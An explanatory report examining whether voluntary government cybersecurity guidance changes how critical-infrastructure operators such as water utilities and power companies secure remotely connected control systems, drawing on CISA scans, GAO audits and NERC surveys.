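# Does Voluntary Government Security Guidance Change How Operators Deploy Risky Automation?

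## What counts as voluntary guidance, and how can its effect be measured?

Voluntary guidance is published government advice that no law requires anyone to follow. It is the usual form of security policy for the companies and public bodies that run power grids, pipelines, water systems and factories. According to the 2017 law review article *Cybersecurity for Infrastructure*, the United States and several other countries regulated these operators only lightly, with binding rules in a handful of sectors. A few sectors have gained rules since then, but there is still no penalty for ignoring much of the new advice.

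A supplier might put cellular modems on a small water utility's pump controllers so that one technician can run six sites from a laptop and nobody has to drive out at night to check a tank. Every month the utility saves money and its manager receives security advice, but following the advice means paying a contractor to rebuild the connection. The manager faces no inspection or fine for doing nothing. Ignoring the advice harms the utility only if someone attacks, and in most years nobody does.

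On 30 July 2026, while attacks on water systems were under way, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent water operators voluntary guidance. CISA (2026) "urges" operators to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, and "recommends" that they route remote access through a gateway, change default passwords and admit only known computers. Attackers had already locked some operators out of their own equipment, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Shea (2026), in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, counted more than 30 affected municipal systems in Minnesota alone.

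### From the sensor to the operator's screen

The equipment in question is operational technology (OT), which the US standards institute NIST defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* as programmable systems and devices that monitor the physical environment, control it or both. At a water tower, for example, a sensor at the base measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet near the pump, reads the measurement and applies a stored rule that starts the pump below four metres and stops it at nine. The controller passes the reading to a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen on which an operator watches the tank, receives alarms and can change either threshold.

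Engineers use the Purdue Model to number the layers of such a system from 0 to 5. CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) use it in their joint guidance on artificial intelligence in OT. Sensors and pumps sit at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2, site-wide monitoring at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. An intruder who stays in levels 4 and 5 can steal bills and emails, but one who reaches level 1 can run a pump dry.

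Security advice is harder to follow in a substation than in an office. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* that an office puts confidentiality first, while a substation puts availability first because a delay of seconds can damage equipment. Operators can rarely stop substation systems for long, and older devices often lack the computing power for encryption or cannot be updated remotely. A manager who puts off a recommended update may therefore have a sound engineering reason, which won't appear in a survey that records only "not done".

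OT was once physically separate from other networks. Operators connected it to allow remote maintenance, billing and data analysis. In small utilities, the connection is often a modem that someone else installed. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) examined a published scan of internet-facing equipment that identified itself as Rockwell Automation controllers. Of 4,131 matched addresses, about 1,500 were cellular modems with a controller behind them. CISA warned in its July alert that such modems may be missing from inventories, so a manager can report in good faith that nothing is exposed and be wrong.

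FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) shows how the chain fails. The attackers connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' programming software, copied the control program and altered or deleted parts of it. They falsified the data on operator screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that a system could enter an unsafe condition without anyone knowing. In the water tower, the sensor would still measure correctly while the pump kept running and the screen showed a normal tank.

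Autonomy adds risk even without an attacker, because it removes the person who would have noticed a problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The concern is greatest for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each step. The agencies' advice on agents is the newest voluntary guidance in this field. "Risky automation" here means remotely connected or autonomous control whose failure or misuse can hurt people or cut off an essential service.

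### From advice to audited rule

Security guidance and requirements range from voluntary advice to enforceable law. An advisory, like CISA's July alert, describes a threat and suggests what to do. A framework, such as the voluntary one NIST published in 2014, is a broader catalogue of practices from which an operator can build a whole security programme. Under self-certification, the operator signs a statement that it has done something, and the authority mostly accepts the statement without checking. A contract condition makes the measure a term of doing business, enforced by a customer or insurer. An audited rule is a legal requirement that someone checks, and failure to comply can bring a penalty.

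One document can fall at several of these points at once. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly. It only encourages private companies to do the same, though its terms may later appear in government contractors' contracts, as the legal news site Inside Privacy noted.

The four sectors sit at different places:

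- Electricity is nearest the audited end. The NERC CIP standards bind owners of the North American high-voltage system, with audits and penalties, but leave most local distribution equipment outside.
- Pipelines moved. American operators worked under voluntary guidelines until a ransomware attack on a major fuel pipeline in May 2021, after which the Transportation Security Administration issued binding directives.
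- Water is mixed. US law requires the larger drinking water systems to assess their risks, write emergency plans and certify that they have done so, while the security measures themselves are mostly recommendations. Two Senate Democrats introduced a bill in August 2026 to set standards, something that Republicans and the industry have long fought, according to Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*.
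- Manufacturing is nearest the advisory end. What binds an American factory's production line is more often a customer's contract than a cybersecurity statute.

Operators can feel pressure to follow guidance that is legally voluntary. In one enforcement alert, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees American drinking water, announced more inspections and possible criminal action over the required assessments. In the same alert, EPA and its partners "strongly recommend" a list of security steps that no law requires. A manager who reads the alert may well expect inspectors to ask about those steps too. If practice then improves, the improvement can't be attributed to the advice alone.

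### Four things that people call adoption

A claim that operators have "adopted" guidance can mean any of four things. Awareness means they know it exists. Stated adoption means they report following it. Observed practice is what an inspection, audit or network scan finds them doing. The fourth meaning, and the one the public cares about, is that they have fewer or milder incidents.

Awareness of guidance, stated adoption, observed practice and incidents are separate measures, and one can change without the next changing. A water manager may read CISA's alert (awareness) and tick "no controllers on the internet" in a survey (stated adoption) but still have a supplier's forgotten modem answering calls from abroad (observed practice). An operator with poor practice may also go for years without an incident.

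For most sectors, even stated adoption is unknown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked in 2022 how far agencies had tracked adoption of the NIST framework, then eight years old. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of 16 sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing in the other nine. One reason is that the agencies have no authority to demand the information, as Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) reported, so operators can decline to provide it. The Department of Energy instead counted requests for its security toolkits, which measures interest rather than adoption.

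Inspections give firmer evidence, but usually about something narrower. Over 70% of the water systems that EPA checked from September 2023 fell short of its requirements, and some still used default passwords, according to Route Fifty's *More than 70% of surveyed water systems failed to meet EPA cyber standards* (2024). The inspectors observed what systems did under a legal duty, so the figure cannot show how many follow voluntary guidance. It also does not give the failure rate for all water systems unless the inspectors chose a representative sample.

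Incident counts are the hardest measure to use because they depend on the attackers as much as on the defenders. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that more than 100 exposed water systems came under attack in July 2026, and the FBI and CISA think hostilities with Iran are the likely reason for the recent escalation. We can infer very little from this increase about whether operators followed advice better or worse than the year before. Measures of severity, such as how many hours a plant ran by hand or whether residents had to boil their water, may be more informative.

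### How volunteers can make a useless programme look good

GAO's 2022 review reports that EPA found a rise of about 32% in the use of recommended controls among 146 water utilities. All of these utilities had asked for and received a security assessment. Utilities that ask for help may differ from the rest, which would introduce self-selection bias.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities. In 300 of them, somebody takes security seriously, and 80% of these have already secured their remote access, compared with only 20% of the other 700. The government now offers a voluntary programme that has no effect. Half of the careful utilities join, and so do a tenth of the others.

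| Group | Utilities | Secure remote access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, careful | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Joined, others | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| All that joined | 220 | 134 | 61% |
| Stayed out, careful | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Stayed out, others | 630 | 126 | 20% |
| All that stayed out | 780 | 246 | 32% |

Members are almost twice as likely to be secure as non-members, and the programme did nothing.

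Measuring the same utilities twice helps less than one might hope. Suppose that over a year the careful utilities improve on their own from 80% to 90%, while the others don't change. Members would rise from 61% to 68%, and non-members only from 32% to 33%. An official could truthfully report that members improved more, even though membership had no effect. EPA's 32% could contain the same illusion or reflect a real effect of the assessments, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which. Choosing participants by lottery from the applicants would settle it, because the applicants not chosen would be just as keen as those chosen.

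### Tests that can separate advice from character

Governments rarely assign security guidance at random, so the useful evidence comes from situations that approximate random assignment. One is an operator that must follow a rule for some of its equipment and receives only a recommendation for the rest. An electric utility, for example, may own high-voltage substations covered by the mandatory NERC CIP standards and local equipment outside them, with the same managers, budget and likely attackers. If the regulated sites are better protected, the utility's general carefulness can't explain the difference. The rule may not be the cause either, since a sensible utility would protect its most important substations better anyway.

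A weaker version compares how different organisations respond to the same text. CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), software flaws that attackers have used, with a repair deadline for each. Since November 2021 the deadlines have been binding for federal agencies and advisory for everyone else. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security firm Bitsight to see who met them. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%. Across all deadlines the average gap was about 15 percentage points.

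That gap is evidence that requiring fixes achieves more than advising them, but it doesn't show how much more. Federal agencies may already have been quicker before the directive, and only data from before November 2021 could rule that out. The scans also covered only about a fifth of the list, and only what is visible from the internet, mostly office and web software. Still, nearly half of these urgent flaws stayed open past the deadline even where fixing them was compulsory.

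The same data show a selection effect among the flaws themselves, because the listed flaws tended to be more severe. Organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones, but nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. Among flaws of medium severity, Edwards found almost no difference in speed between listed and unlisted flaws.

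Another approach is to compare a sector's practices before and after mandatory rules arrive, as they did for pipelines in 2021. But rules tend to follow frightening incidents. After the May 2021 attack, every pipeline company had a new reason to spend money on security, with or without a directive. Comparing pipelines with a sector that saw the same headlines but stayed voluntary helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of fear. Data for such a comparison are scarce, and the seven industry representatives whose views appear in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) said the government has yet to establish metrics of regulatory effectiveness.

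Scanning networks before and after a notice measures its effect without relying on surveys or volunteers. In October 2024 the scanning company Censys found nearly 400 control screens of American water facilities on the internet, all running the same software. Anyone with a browser could read 264 of them and operate another 40. Censys gave the list to EPA, whose regional offices contacted the utilities. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that 24% of the open systems were secured within nine days and 58% after about a month. By May 2025, fewer than 20 of the more than 300 were still open. Because internet addresses change, the researchers tracked each system by its security certificate and page title, so a system that had only changed address did not count as fixed.

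Hundreds of utilities would probably not have closed their screens in the same few months without the notice. But that effect came from a regulator telling specific owners about a specific fault, with the software's manufacturer helping to repair it, and a general bulletin does much less.

Scan counts also need careful interpretation. Censys found 3,891 American addresses with exposed Rockwell controllers on 7 April 2026, the day the FBI and CISA first published their advisory on Iranian attacks. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) put the figure at 2,945 on 30 July. Cheek argues that two snapshots cannot show that the advisory cut exposure by a quarter, because many of the devices go offline and come back. His own collection found 1,512 controllers at a single point in time and 2,810 over a month. Some of the decline may come from utilities that took the advice, and some from modems that happened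 to be offline on 30 July.

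## How many operators follow guidance that nobody enforces?

Nobody knows for most sectors, although the US government has been trying to find out for years. In the few surveys available, roughly 60 to 70% of organisations said they had adopted such guidance, but all the surveys relied on organisations that chose to answer. CISA's internet scans give better evidence because they measure practice directly, but they cover only organisations that asked to be scanned.

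### Counting the users of the NIST framework

The framework that NIST published in February 2014 is the longest-running case. Its users are hard to count, partly because "using" it can mean very little. At the time of GAO's 2022 audit, the framework divided security into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), 23 categories and 108 specific outcomes. An operator compares its current state with these outcomes, picks a target state and plans how to get there. A utility that has done only the comparison can truthfully say that it uses the framework, even if it hasn't changed any of its security practices.

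In 2018 GAO found that none of the lead agencies, the federal departments responsible for each sector, had measured use of the framework. By 2020 two of the nine agencies had a method for doing so, according to GAO. By the 2022 audit the agencies had results or first steps in seven sectors, but they had counted very different things:

| Sector | What the lead agency counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
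| Defence industry | Contracts with a clause requiring NIST security measures | About 95% |
| Government facilities | Federal agencies' risk reports | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk |
| Water | Utilities using the framework, from voluntary assessments | 146 of 264 eligible |
| Energy | Toolkit downloads and a poll of company experts | 71% of respondents used the framework |
| Information technology | Survey answers from 100 businesses | 63 used the framework |
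| Transport | Survey answers | 857 answers, not yet analysed |
| Food and agriculture | Request to about 350 representatives | Too few answers to be useful |

The first three rows are the sectors where GAO considered adoption to have been determined, but in two of them adoption was not voluntary. Defence contractors must accept the clause as a condition of the contract, and a presidential order of May 2017 required federal agencies to use the framework. Accepting the clause does not show that a contractor follows it, and in 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department did not always check this consistently. A year after the presidential order, almost three quarters of the agencies were at risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. Water is therefore the only sector where the government had determined adoption among volunteers, and there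 it assessed only utilities that had asked for help.

The energy poll went to 145 security experts at 77 companies. Of the respondents, 59% reported using both the framework and the Department of Energy's own security model, and another 12% used the framework alone. The department also asked about benefits, and no more than about a fifth reported any one improvement. Of the 57 members who answered questions about their use of the framework, 12 reported better basic practices, 11 better risk management and seven better incident response. The poll probably overstates use of the framework, since companies that ignore it have little reason to respond.

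Agencies gave GAO several reasons for low adoption and for knowing so little about it, besides their lack of authority to demand answers. Industry councils said that operators lacked money, staff or skills, that other priorities came before cybersecurity, or that existing regulations were an obstacle. EPA officials still saw a lack of cybersecurity knowledge among water utilities as a barrier. The Department of Health and Human Services said that the pandemic and a rise in ransomware had drawn attention away from measuring adoption. Officials at the Treasury, the lead agency for banks, thought that financial firms were unlikely to implement the framework unless their regulators required it. This is only an opinion, but it comes from the department whose job is to encourage voluntary use.

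### Recommendations closed, question open

In 2020, GAO made nine recommendations asking lead agencies to collect and report the improvements that came from using the framework. It has since closed seven of them, but sometimes because the agency had made a reasonable attempt, so the closures don't show that the government now has this information for most sectors.

The food sector is the clearest example. After sending several requests for information, the Department of Agriculture concluded in January 2025 that the extent of adoption was unknown, because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. The recommendation is now marked as implemented.

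Other agencies did get numbers, but from self-reports. Hospitals that responded to a survey published in April 2023 had adopted 70.7% of the framework. That figure is the share of the framework in place, not the share of hospitals using it, so it isn't comparable with the 71% from the energy poll. A contractor analysed self-assessments for the Department of Energy in 2023 and found strengths and weaknesses, but by July 2025 the department had not reported any sector-wide improvement. As for the Treasury, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) criticised the financial sector's plan in June for being out of date and having no way to measure progress.

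In January 2024 GAO found that none of the lead agencies for manufacturing, energy, healthcare and transport had determined how far their sectors followed NIST's recommended practices against ransomware. By mid-2026 only the health department had satisfied GAO, by analysing healthcare organisations' answers in a self-assessment tool. The Department of Energy said it had not completed a separate study because its priorities and resources had shifted.

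The Department of Transportation rejected the request. It argued that a survey would give only a snapshot, and that it could neither verify voluntary answers nor present them as comprehensive. GAO replied that even a snapshot provides a baseline and that limited data can help agencies find gaps. The department's objection is good if the aim is a percentage for the whole sector, but weaker if the aim is to detect change. To do that, the department could resurvey the organisations behind its 857 earlier answers, though it would still be relying on what they say they do.

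### What CISA inferred from its scans

CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals avoid some of these problems because they are shorter and more concrete than the framework. The White House ordered performance goals for critical infrastructure in July 2021, and CISA published its list for all sectors in October 2022. Two of the goals are to fix known exploited vulnerabilities on equipment that faces the internet and to run no exploitable services there. Exploitable services are programs, such as remote desktop, that accept outside connections and can give an attacker a way in. An outsider can check whether an operator meets both goals without asking the operator.

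CISA runs a free service that scans the internet-facing systems of any organisation that enrols. In January 2025 it published an adoption report covering 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that were in the service between August 2022 and August 2024. The report used the scans to infer progress on six of the goals. The scans measure actual practice, which is an advance on the surveys, but they don't show why a service disappeared. If a utility closes its remote desktop connection because an insurer insists, that counts as progress on the goal, even if nobody at the utility has heard of CISA's list.

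The results are mixed. The average number of exploitable services per organisation fell from about 12 to about 8. The total fell by 79% among private operators but rose by about 95% among state and local bodies. CISA named healthcare, water, communications and government, but not energy or manufacturing, as the sectors where adoption had the most impact, and said it had strong partnerships with all four named sectors.

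The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the group kept changing. Enrolment grew from 3,874 to 7,791 during the study. (CISA gives the growth as 201%, but the chart in its report shows that the final number is 201% of the first, so the growth is 101%.) Multiplying the averages by enrolment gives roughly 46,000 exploitable services at the start and 62,000 at the end, so the scans found about a third more in total even though the average per organisation was a third lower.

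This could happen without any improvement. If, hypothetically, the original 3,874 organisations had each kept all 12 of their services and the newcomers were smaller and had four each, the overall average would be almost exactly 8. CISA's figures are consistent with this case, but they would look the same if the original members had done a lot of work and the newcomers had arrived with as many services as the others.

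The 79% drop among private operators is more convincing, because new members can only add to a total. Either private operators closed many services, or some operators that had many of them left the programme. In either case, a few large networks could account for most of the change. The 95% rise among state and local bodies is weak evidence that each body became more exposed, because their total would rise by 100% if twice as many enrolled and each had the same exposure as before.

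The study also has almost no baseline data. It starts in August 2022, less than three months before the goals came out, and CISA did not measure OT exposure until after they did. We therefore can't tell from the report whether the goals led operators to take more pumps and controllers off the internet, which is the change that matters most for physical safety.

### A better study with a smaller effect

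*Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, an earlier analysis by CISA staff members Radesky, Beach and Colombo, had a stronger design. It followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had all enrolled before April 2022, so newcomers could not change the average. Its data also began six months before the goals came out.

In April 2022 these organisations had an average of 0.58 known exploited vulnerabilities each. The average was 0.49 in October, when CISA published the goals, and 0.30 in June 2023. CISA stressed that the decline became consistent only after publication, and the average had indeed risen slightly in July 2022. But overall it fell by about 0.015 a month between April and October, and at that pace it would have reached 0.37 by June 2023. That leaves about 0.07, or a little over a third of the drop since October, that the goals or other new developments could explain. One such development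 was a CISA pilot programme, announced in early 2023, that warned organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs use.

GAO later accepted the decline from April 2022 to June 2023 as evidence of improvement when it closed its recommendation to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. About a third of that decline happened before the goals existed.

The same organisations hardly changed which services they exposed. Radesky and colleagues compared the share running each type of service before the goals with the share in the eight months after:

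| Service | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| File transfer (FTP) | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Remote desktop | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Telnet, an old remote login method | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Windows file sharing (SMB) | 6.1% | 6.5% |

Most of the other services fell by a few tenths of a point. These volunteers, who had CISA's scan results as well as its advice, fixed a good part of their known flaws but left nearly all of their risky services running. One plausible reason is that fixing a flaw often means installing an update, while closing a remote connection means finding another way to do the work people used it for, such as running unstaffed sites.

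These figures and the later adoption report measure different things, since an organisation can close some of its remote desktop connections and still count as running the service. But the figures make it harder to credit the goals with the whole fall from 12 services to 8. A strong effect on exposed services should have begun to appear among these 3,500 organisations by June 2023.

Newly enrolled organisations did better, cutting their exposure by an average of 20% within three months of joining the scanning service. This fits what happened when EPA told the owners of exposed water systems about their specific faults. But the service may not have caused all of the drop, because an organisation that has just decided to deal with its security problems is likely to enrol and start fixing things in the same month.

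### Goals 2.0 and the limits of scanning

CISA released version 2.0 of the goals in December 2025. According to *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the new version matches the latest revision of the NIST framework and adds a part on governance, which covers accountability, risk management and making security part of daily operations. The governance part is sensible, since a company where nobody is responsible for security will probably not keep up the other measures for long. But a scanner can't detect whether a board has put someone in charge, so checking whether operators follow this part requires interviews, inspections or a return to asking operators what they do.

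GAO noted that the six goals in the adoption report matched eight of NIST's practices against ransomware, and it wanted evidence on the others. The Department of Homeland Security replied that CISA's advisers had assessed manufacturers on every goal. As of July 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation for manufacturing as partly addressed because the department had not shown how it assessed adoption of the other practices.

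### Patching under orders and on advice

Federal agencies are required to fix the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, while other organisations are only advised to, so researchers can compare the two groups. On critical flaws with a one-week deadline, Edwards found federal agencies ahead by 19 percentage points.

Binding Operational Directive 22-01, the 2021 order that set those deadlines, made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. If the directive caused that gap, a deadline and a duty to report can have a considerable effect without fines.

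Part of the gap may come from other differences. Federal agencies must let CISA scan their systems, while private organisations have to volunteer. A closer comparison would be between agencies and private organisations enrolled in the scanning service, because both get CISA's scan results but only the agencies are under orders. Any remaining gap would be better evidence for the effect of the order, although federal agencies would still differ in budgets, staff and the kind of software they run. CISA holds the scan data for both groups.

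CISA is changing the rules for agencies with its June 2026 order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it described as "harmonizing and improving" two earlier directives, 22-01 and a 2019 one on internet-accessible systems. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that the new directive supersedes and revokes both. The list of known exploited vulnerabilities continues, but whether a flaw is on it is now only one of four factors that set the deadline. The others are whether the affected equipment is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control.

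Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous cases, such as a listed flaw in publicly exposed equipment that attackers can exploit automatically, and 14 or 60 days to fix less urgent ones. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the update. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had only days to install fixes in October 2026, when attackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

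CISA also encourages state and local governments and infrastructure operators to follow the new directive, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Three days is a hard target for a plant or substation where engineers have to test an update before they install it. But the four questions also suggest another response. An operator can take a vulnerable controller off the internet, which ends its public exposure and generally makes the flaw less urgent. Similarly, FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, does not require cloud providers to fix a flaw fully once they have reduced the danger enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. A scan that counted only installed updates would miss these measures and record a careful operator as slow.

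Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start working to the new deadlines, so nobody can measure the effect yet. Once scan data arrive, they should allow a better test than the original list did, because there are now years of repair times from before the change. Researchers can check whether agencies get faster at repairing the flaws that now have a three-day limit, and whether private organisations, which have received the same advice but are not required to follow it, get faster too.

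## Did power and pipeline companies act differently once guidance became a rule?

Power and pipeline companies probably did act differently once guidance became a rule, but by less than the best-known figures suggest. American power companies give the best evidence because, within a few years, they received both advice and binding rules on cybersecurity from NERC, the body that writes the standards for the high-voltage grid. Pipeline companies went from advice to orders within weeks in 2021, but the government had measured very little before the change.

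### The generator test and the advisory

In a March 2007 test code-named Aurora, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, wrecked an electric generator, showing that an attacker could do so remotely. A generator has to turn in step with the alternating current of the grid it feeds, and a small computer called a protective relay controls the breaker that connects the two. Someone who reaches the relay over a network can disconnect the generator, let it drift out of step and reconnect it, and the grid then wrenches the heavy rotor back into step. At a hearing in October 2007, subcommittee chairman James Langevin passed on officials' warning that the same method could damage larger generators (House Committee on Homeland Security, *To Secure the Electric Grid*, 2009).

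According to *Statement of James R. Langevin* (Langevin, 2008), the nuclear sector required all its members on 20 June 2007 to carry out short-, medium- and long-term protections. A day later, NERC sent the rest of the electricity sector an advisory recommending similar steps. By October, Langevin said, the nuclear operators had made good progress, but nobody could tell how many other utilities were following the advice. He attributed the difference to legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could make demands of its plants, but FERC, the federal regulator that supervises NERC, had not yet approved any mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid.

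Both groups faced the same threat in the same week, which makes this close to an ideal comparison. But Langevin gave no figures for the nuclear plants, and their regulator had been issuing cybersecurity orders since 2003. The plants' quick response may be due as much to that experience as to the requirement of 20 June.

NERC described the three parts of its advisory in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), the record of a May 2008 hearing. In the first, utilities were to spend up to 180 days on steps such as tightening remote access to relays and training the staff who used them. The second covered steps that would take longer. The third listed emergency settings, such as disabling the remote closing of breakers, which utilities only had to be ready to apply if an attack began.

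Some owners may never have received the advisory. NERC's president, Richard Sergel, testified that in 2007 NERC had no contact list for all 1,800 owners, operators and users of the grid, so it distributed the advisory through trade associations. Rick Boucher, who chaired a different House subcommittee, nevertheless said it had gone to 1,800 owners and operators.

### NERC's survey

At the October 2007 hearing, a NERC vice-president testified that the recommended steps had been taken or were under way on about 75% of the transmission grid. When asked whether this was anecdotal, he said they were hard numbers. NERC sent out its survey two days later. Its staff then told the committee that the information came from a September meeting in St Louis, but none of the attendees could confirm discussing the subject with NERC. In its written evidence of May 2008, NERC attributed the estimate to phone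 calls, meetings, a few unsolicited reports and its own knowledge of who owned which parts of the grid.

The survey asked utilities to mark each measure "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". NERC sent it to 65 contacts, some of whom passed it on, and received 105 responses on behalf of 133 companies. In 32 responses, utilities said the advisory did not apply to any of their equipment. Utilities marked 60% of the applicable measures complete and 34% in progress, which NERC called a responsible and appropriate response.

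The 60% mixes protections with plans. Six of the 13 items concerned only the preparation of the emergency settings. Separating these from the other seven gives a less flattering picture:

| Applicable answers | Complete | In progress | Not performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for emergency settings | 255 (72%) | 79 (22%) | 20 (6%) |
| Protections to put in place | 206 (50%) | 177 (43%) | 25 (6%) |
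| All | 461 (60%) | 256 (34%) | 45 (6%) |

Utilities reported finishing only about half of the work that would have made a relay harder to reach. But their answers were due on 2 November, 134 days after the advisory, and the 180 days had not run out.

A utility could also tick "in progress" if it had held only one meeting or planned to finish in ten years. Kelliher (2008), in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats*, explained that FERC, which he chaired, could not rely on the answers because they did not identify the facilities concerned, the steps each utility was taking or the dates by which it would take them. They also gave no reasons where a utility was doing nothing.

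### Thirty interviews and four verdicts

In October 2007, FERC asked the White House budget office, which must approve such requests, to let it order utilities to report what they had done in response to the voluntary advice. Trade associations representing most of the affected companies worried that FERC could not keep the answers secret, and FERC shelved the order. It then had to ask utilities to volunteer the information.

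Starting in February 2008, FERC staff interviewed 30 utilities for six to eight hours each. They picked large and small companies from across the 48 contiguous states, some that mainly generated power and some that mainly transmitted it. The sample was small, but every company they picked agreed to take part, so it avoided the self-selection that distorts most figures on voluntary guidance. The staff could also ask follow-up questions and look at documents.

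Officials and politicians then summed up the results in very different ways. In May, Kelliher told the Homeland Security subcommittee that no company interviewed so far had ignored the advisory and that every one had made progress. By September, with all 30 interviews done, he had changed this to "almost every entity", and he added that much work remained and that "in large part, the Aurora threat remains". In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008), the record of the same September hearing, Boucher stated that 23 of the 30 were not in compliance. One utility had a ten-year schedule for measures due within 180 days, and another had never changed the factory-installed user names and passwords on its control computers. Dingell, the chairman of the full committee, said in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*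 that only two or three of the 30 had adequately mitigated the threat.

These statements need not conflict. If a utility had changed the passwords at half of its substations and had a plan for the rest, NERC's survey would count it as in progress, and Kelliher would count it among the companies that had moved forward. Boucher would presumably class it as non-compliant because it had missed the deadline, and Dingell as unprotected because an attacker could still get into the other half. When Langevin asked in May whether NERC or FERC was right, Kelliher replied that both accounts might be true because the two agencies had asked different questions.

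The count of 23 should be treated with some caution, because Boucher did not define compliance and Kelliher's account of the interviews contained no count. Boucher was also presenting a draft bill to give FERC new powers, and 23 failures out of 30 supported the case for it. Still, even Kelliher, who wanted the same powers but gave a milder description, did not think the advisory had dealt with the problem.

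### The part that vague advice played

All of the utilities that FERC interviewed asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. FERC staff found that compliance varied widely and attributed this to each company's own interpretation of the threat. A year later, Joseph McClelland, who ran FERC's reliability office, told Congress that the advisory had left companies unsure which protections they needed and for which equipment (McClelland, 2009, *Testimony of Joseph McClelland*).

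Part of the vagueness came from secrecy. Langevin criticised the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the test, for not providing more technical details to support the results. NERC did not have all the details either. In SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*, Tim Roxey, NERC's Aurora specialist, recalled in 2010 that "there was a lot of confusion". An engineer who does not know exactly how the attack works can't judge whether a given relay is exposed, and disconnecting relays as a precaution has a drawback, since utilities use remote access to restore power.

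Kelliher argued that alerts tend to be general when nobody has to obey them. This is plausible, because a regulator that can fine a company has to spell out what the company must do. But the first mandatory standards, which FERC approved in January 2008, show that binding text can be vague too. Utilities were to apply them using "reasonable business judgment". The standards let a utility skip some steps if it documented its "acceptance of risk", and did not require it to replace equipment to carry out steps that applied only if "technically feasible". FERC ordered NERC to remove the first two phrases and to set conditions for using the third. In May 2009, 16 months after the approval, NERC filed a version without the first two.

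The interviews contain evidence for two explanations of the poor response to the Aurora advisory, unwillingness and confusion. A utility doesn't need secret engineering data to change a factory password, and a ten-year schedule for a 180-day task suggests low priority rather than confusion. But all the utilities asked for more detail, which they would have had little reason to do if they were simply dismissing the threat. An order with the same wording would probably have dealt with the passwords and the schedule but left much of the confusion about relays unresolved.

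NERC's next attempt dealt with both problems. By 2010 it had three levels of alerts. An "advisory" only informs, a "recommendation" suggests specific actions, and an "essential action" describes steps that NERC's board considers necessary for grid reliability. NERC can't fine companies for ignoring the actions in any of these alerts, but companies that receive a recommendation or an essential action must report how they responded. In October 2010 NERC issued a recommendation on Aurora to about 1,900 companies, backed by a technical library that its specialists had spent three years compiling with federal experts. Companies had to report their progress by mid-December and every six months after that until they had finished. The protections themselves stayed voluntary, although the headline in SC Magazine suggested otherwise.

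### The Stuxnet figures

Stuxnet is a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by attacking Siemens industrial control systems. After it became public in June 2010, NERC recommended 12 protective measures to power companies. Five were already part of a mandatory standard or became part of one, and the other seven were voluntary.

In January 2013 two House Democrats, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, sent 15 questions about grid security to more than 150 utilities and asked, among other things, how many measures of each kind they had taken. Over 60% replied. The report on the answers, published by what is now the Office of Senator Markey, gives these results:

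| Type of utility | Complied with the five mandatory measures | Took most or all of the seven voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | 41 of 45 (91%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Municipal or cooperative | 25 of 30 (83%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Federal | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

Far more utilities took the required measures against the worm than the recommended ones. Because the same utilities faced the same worm, this appears to be strong evidence for rules, but several features of the survey probably exaggerate the difference.

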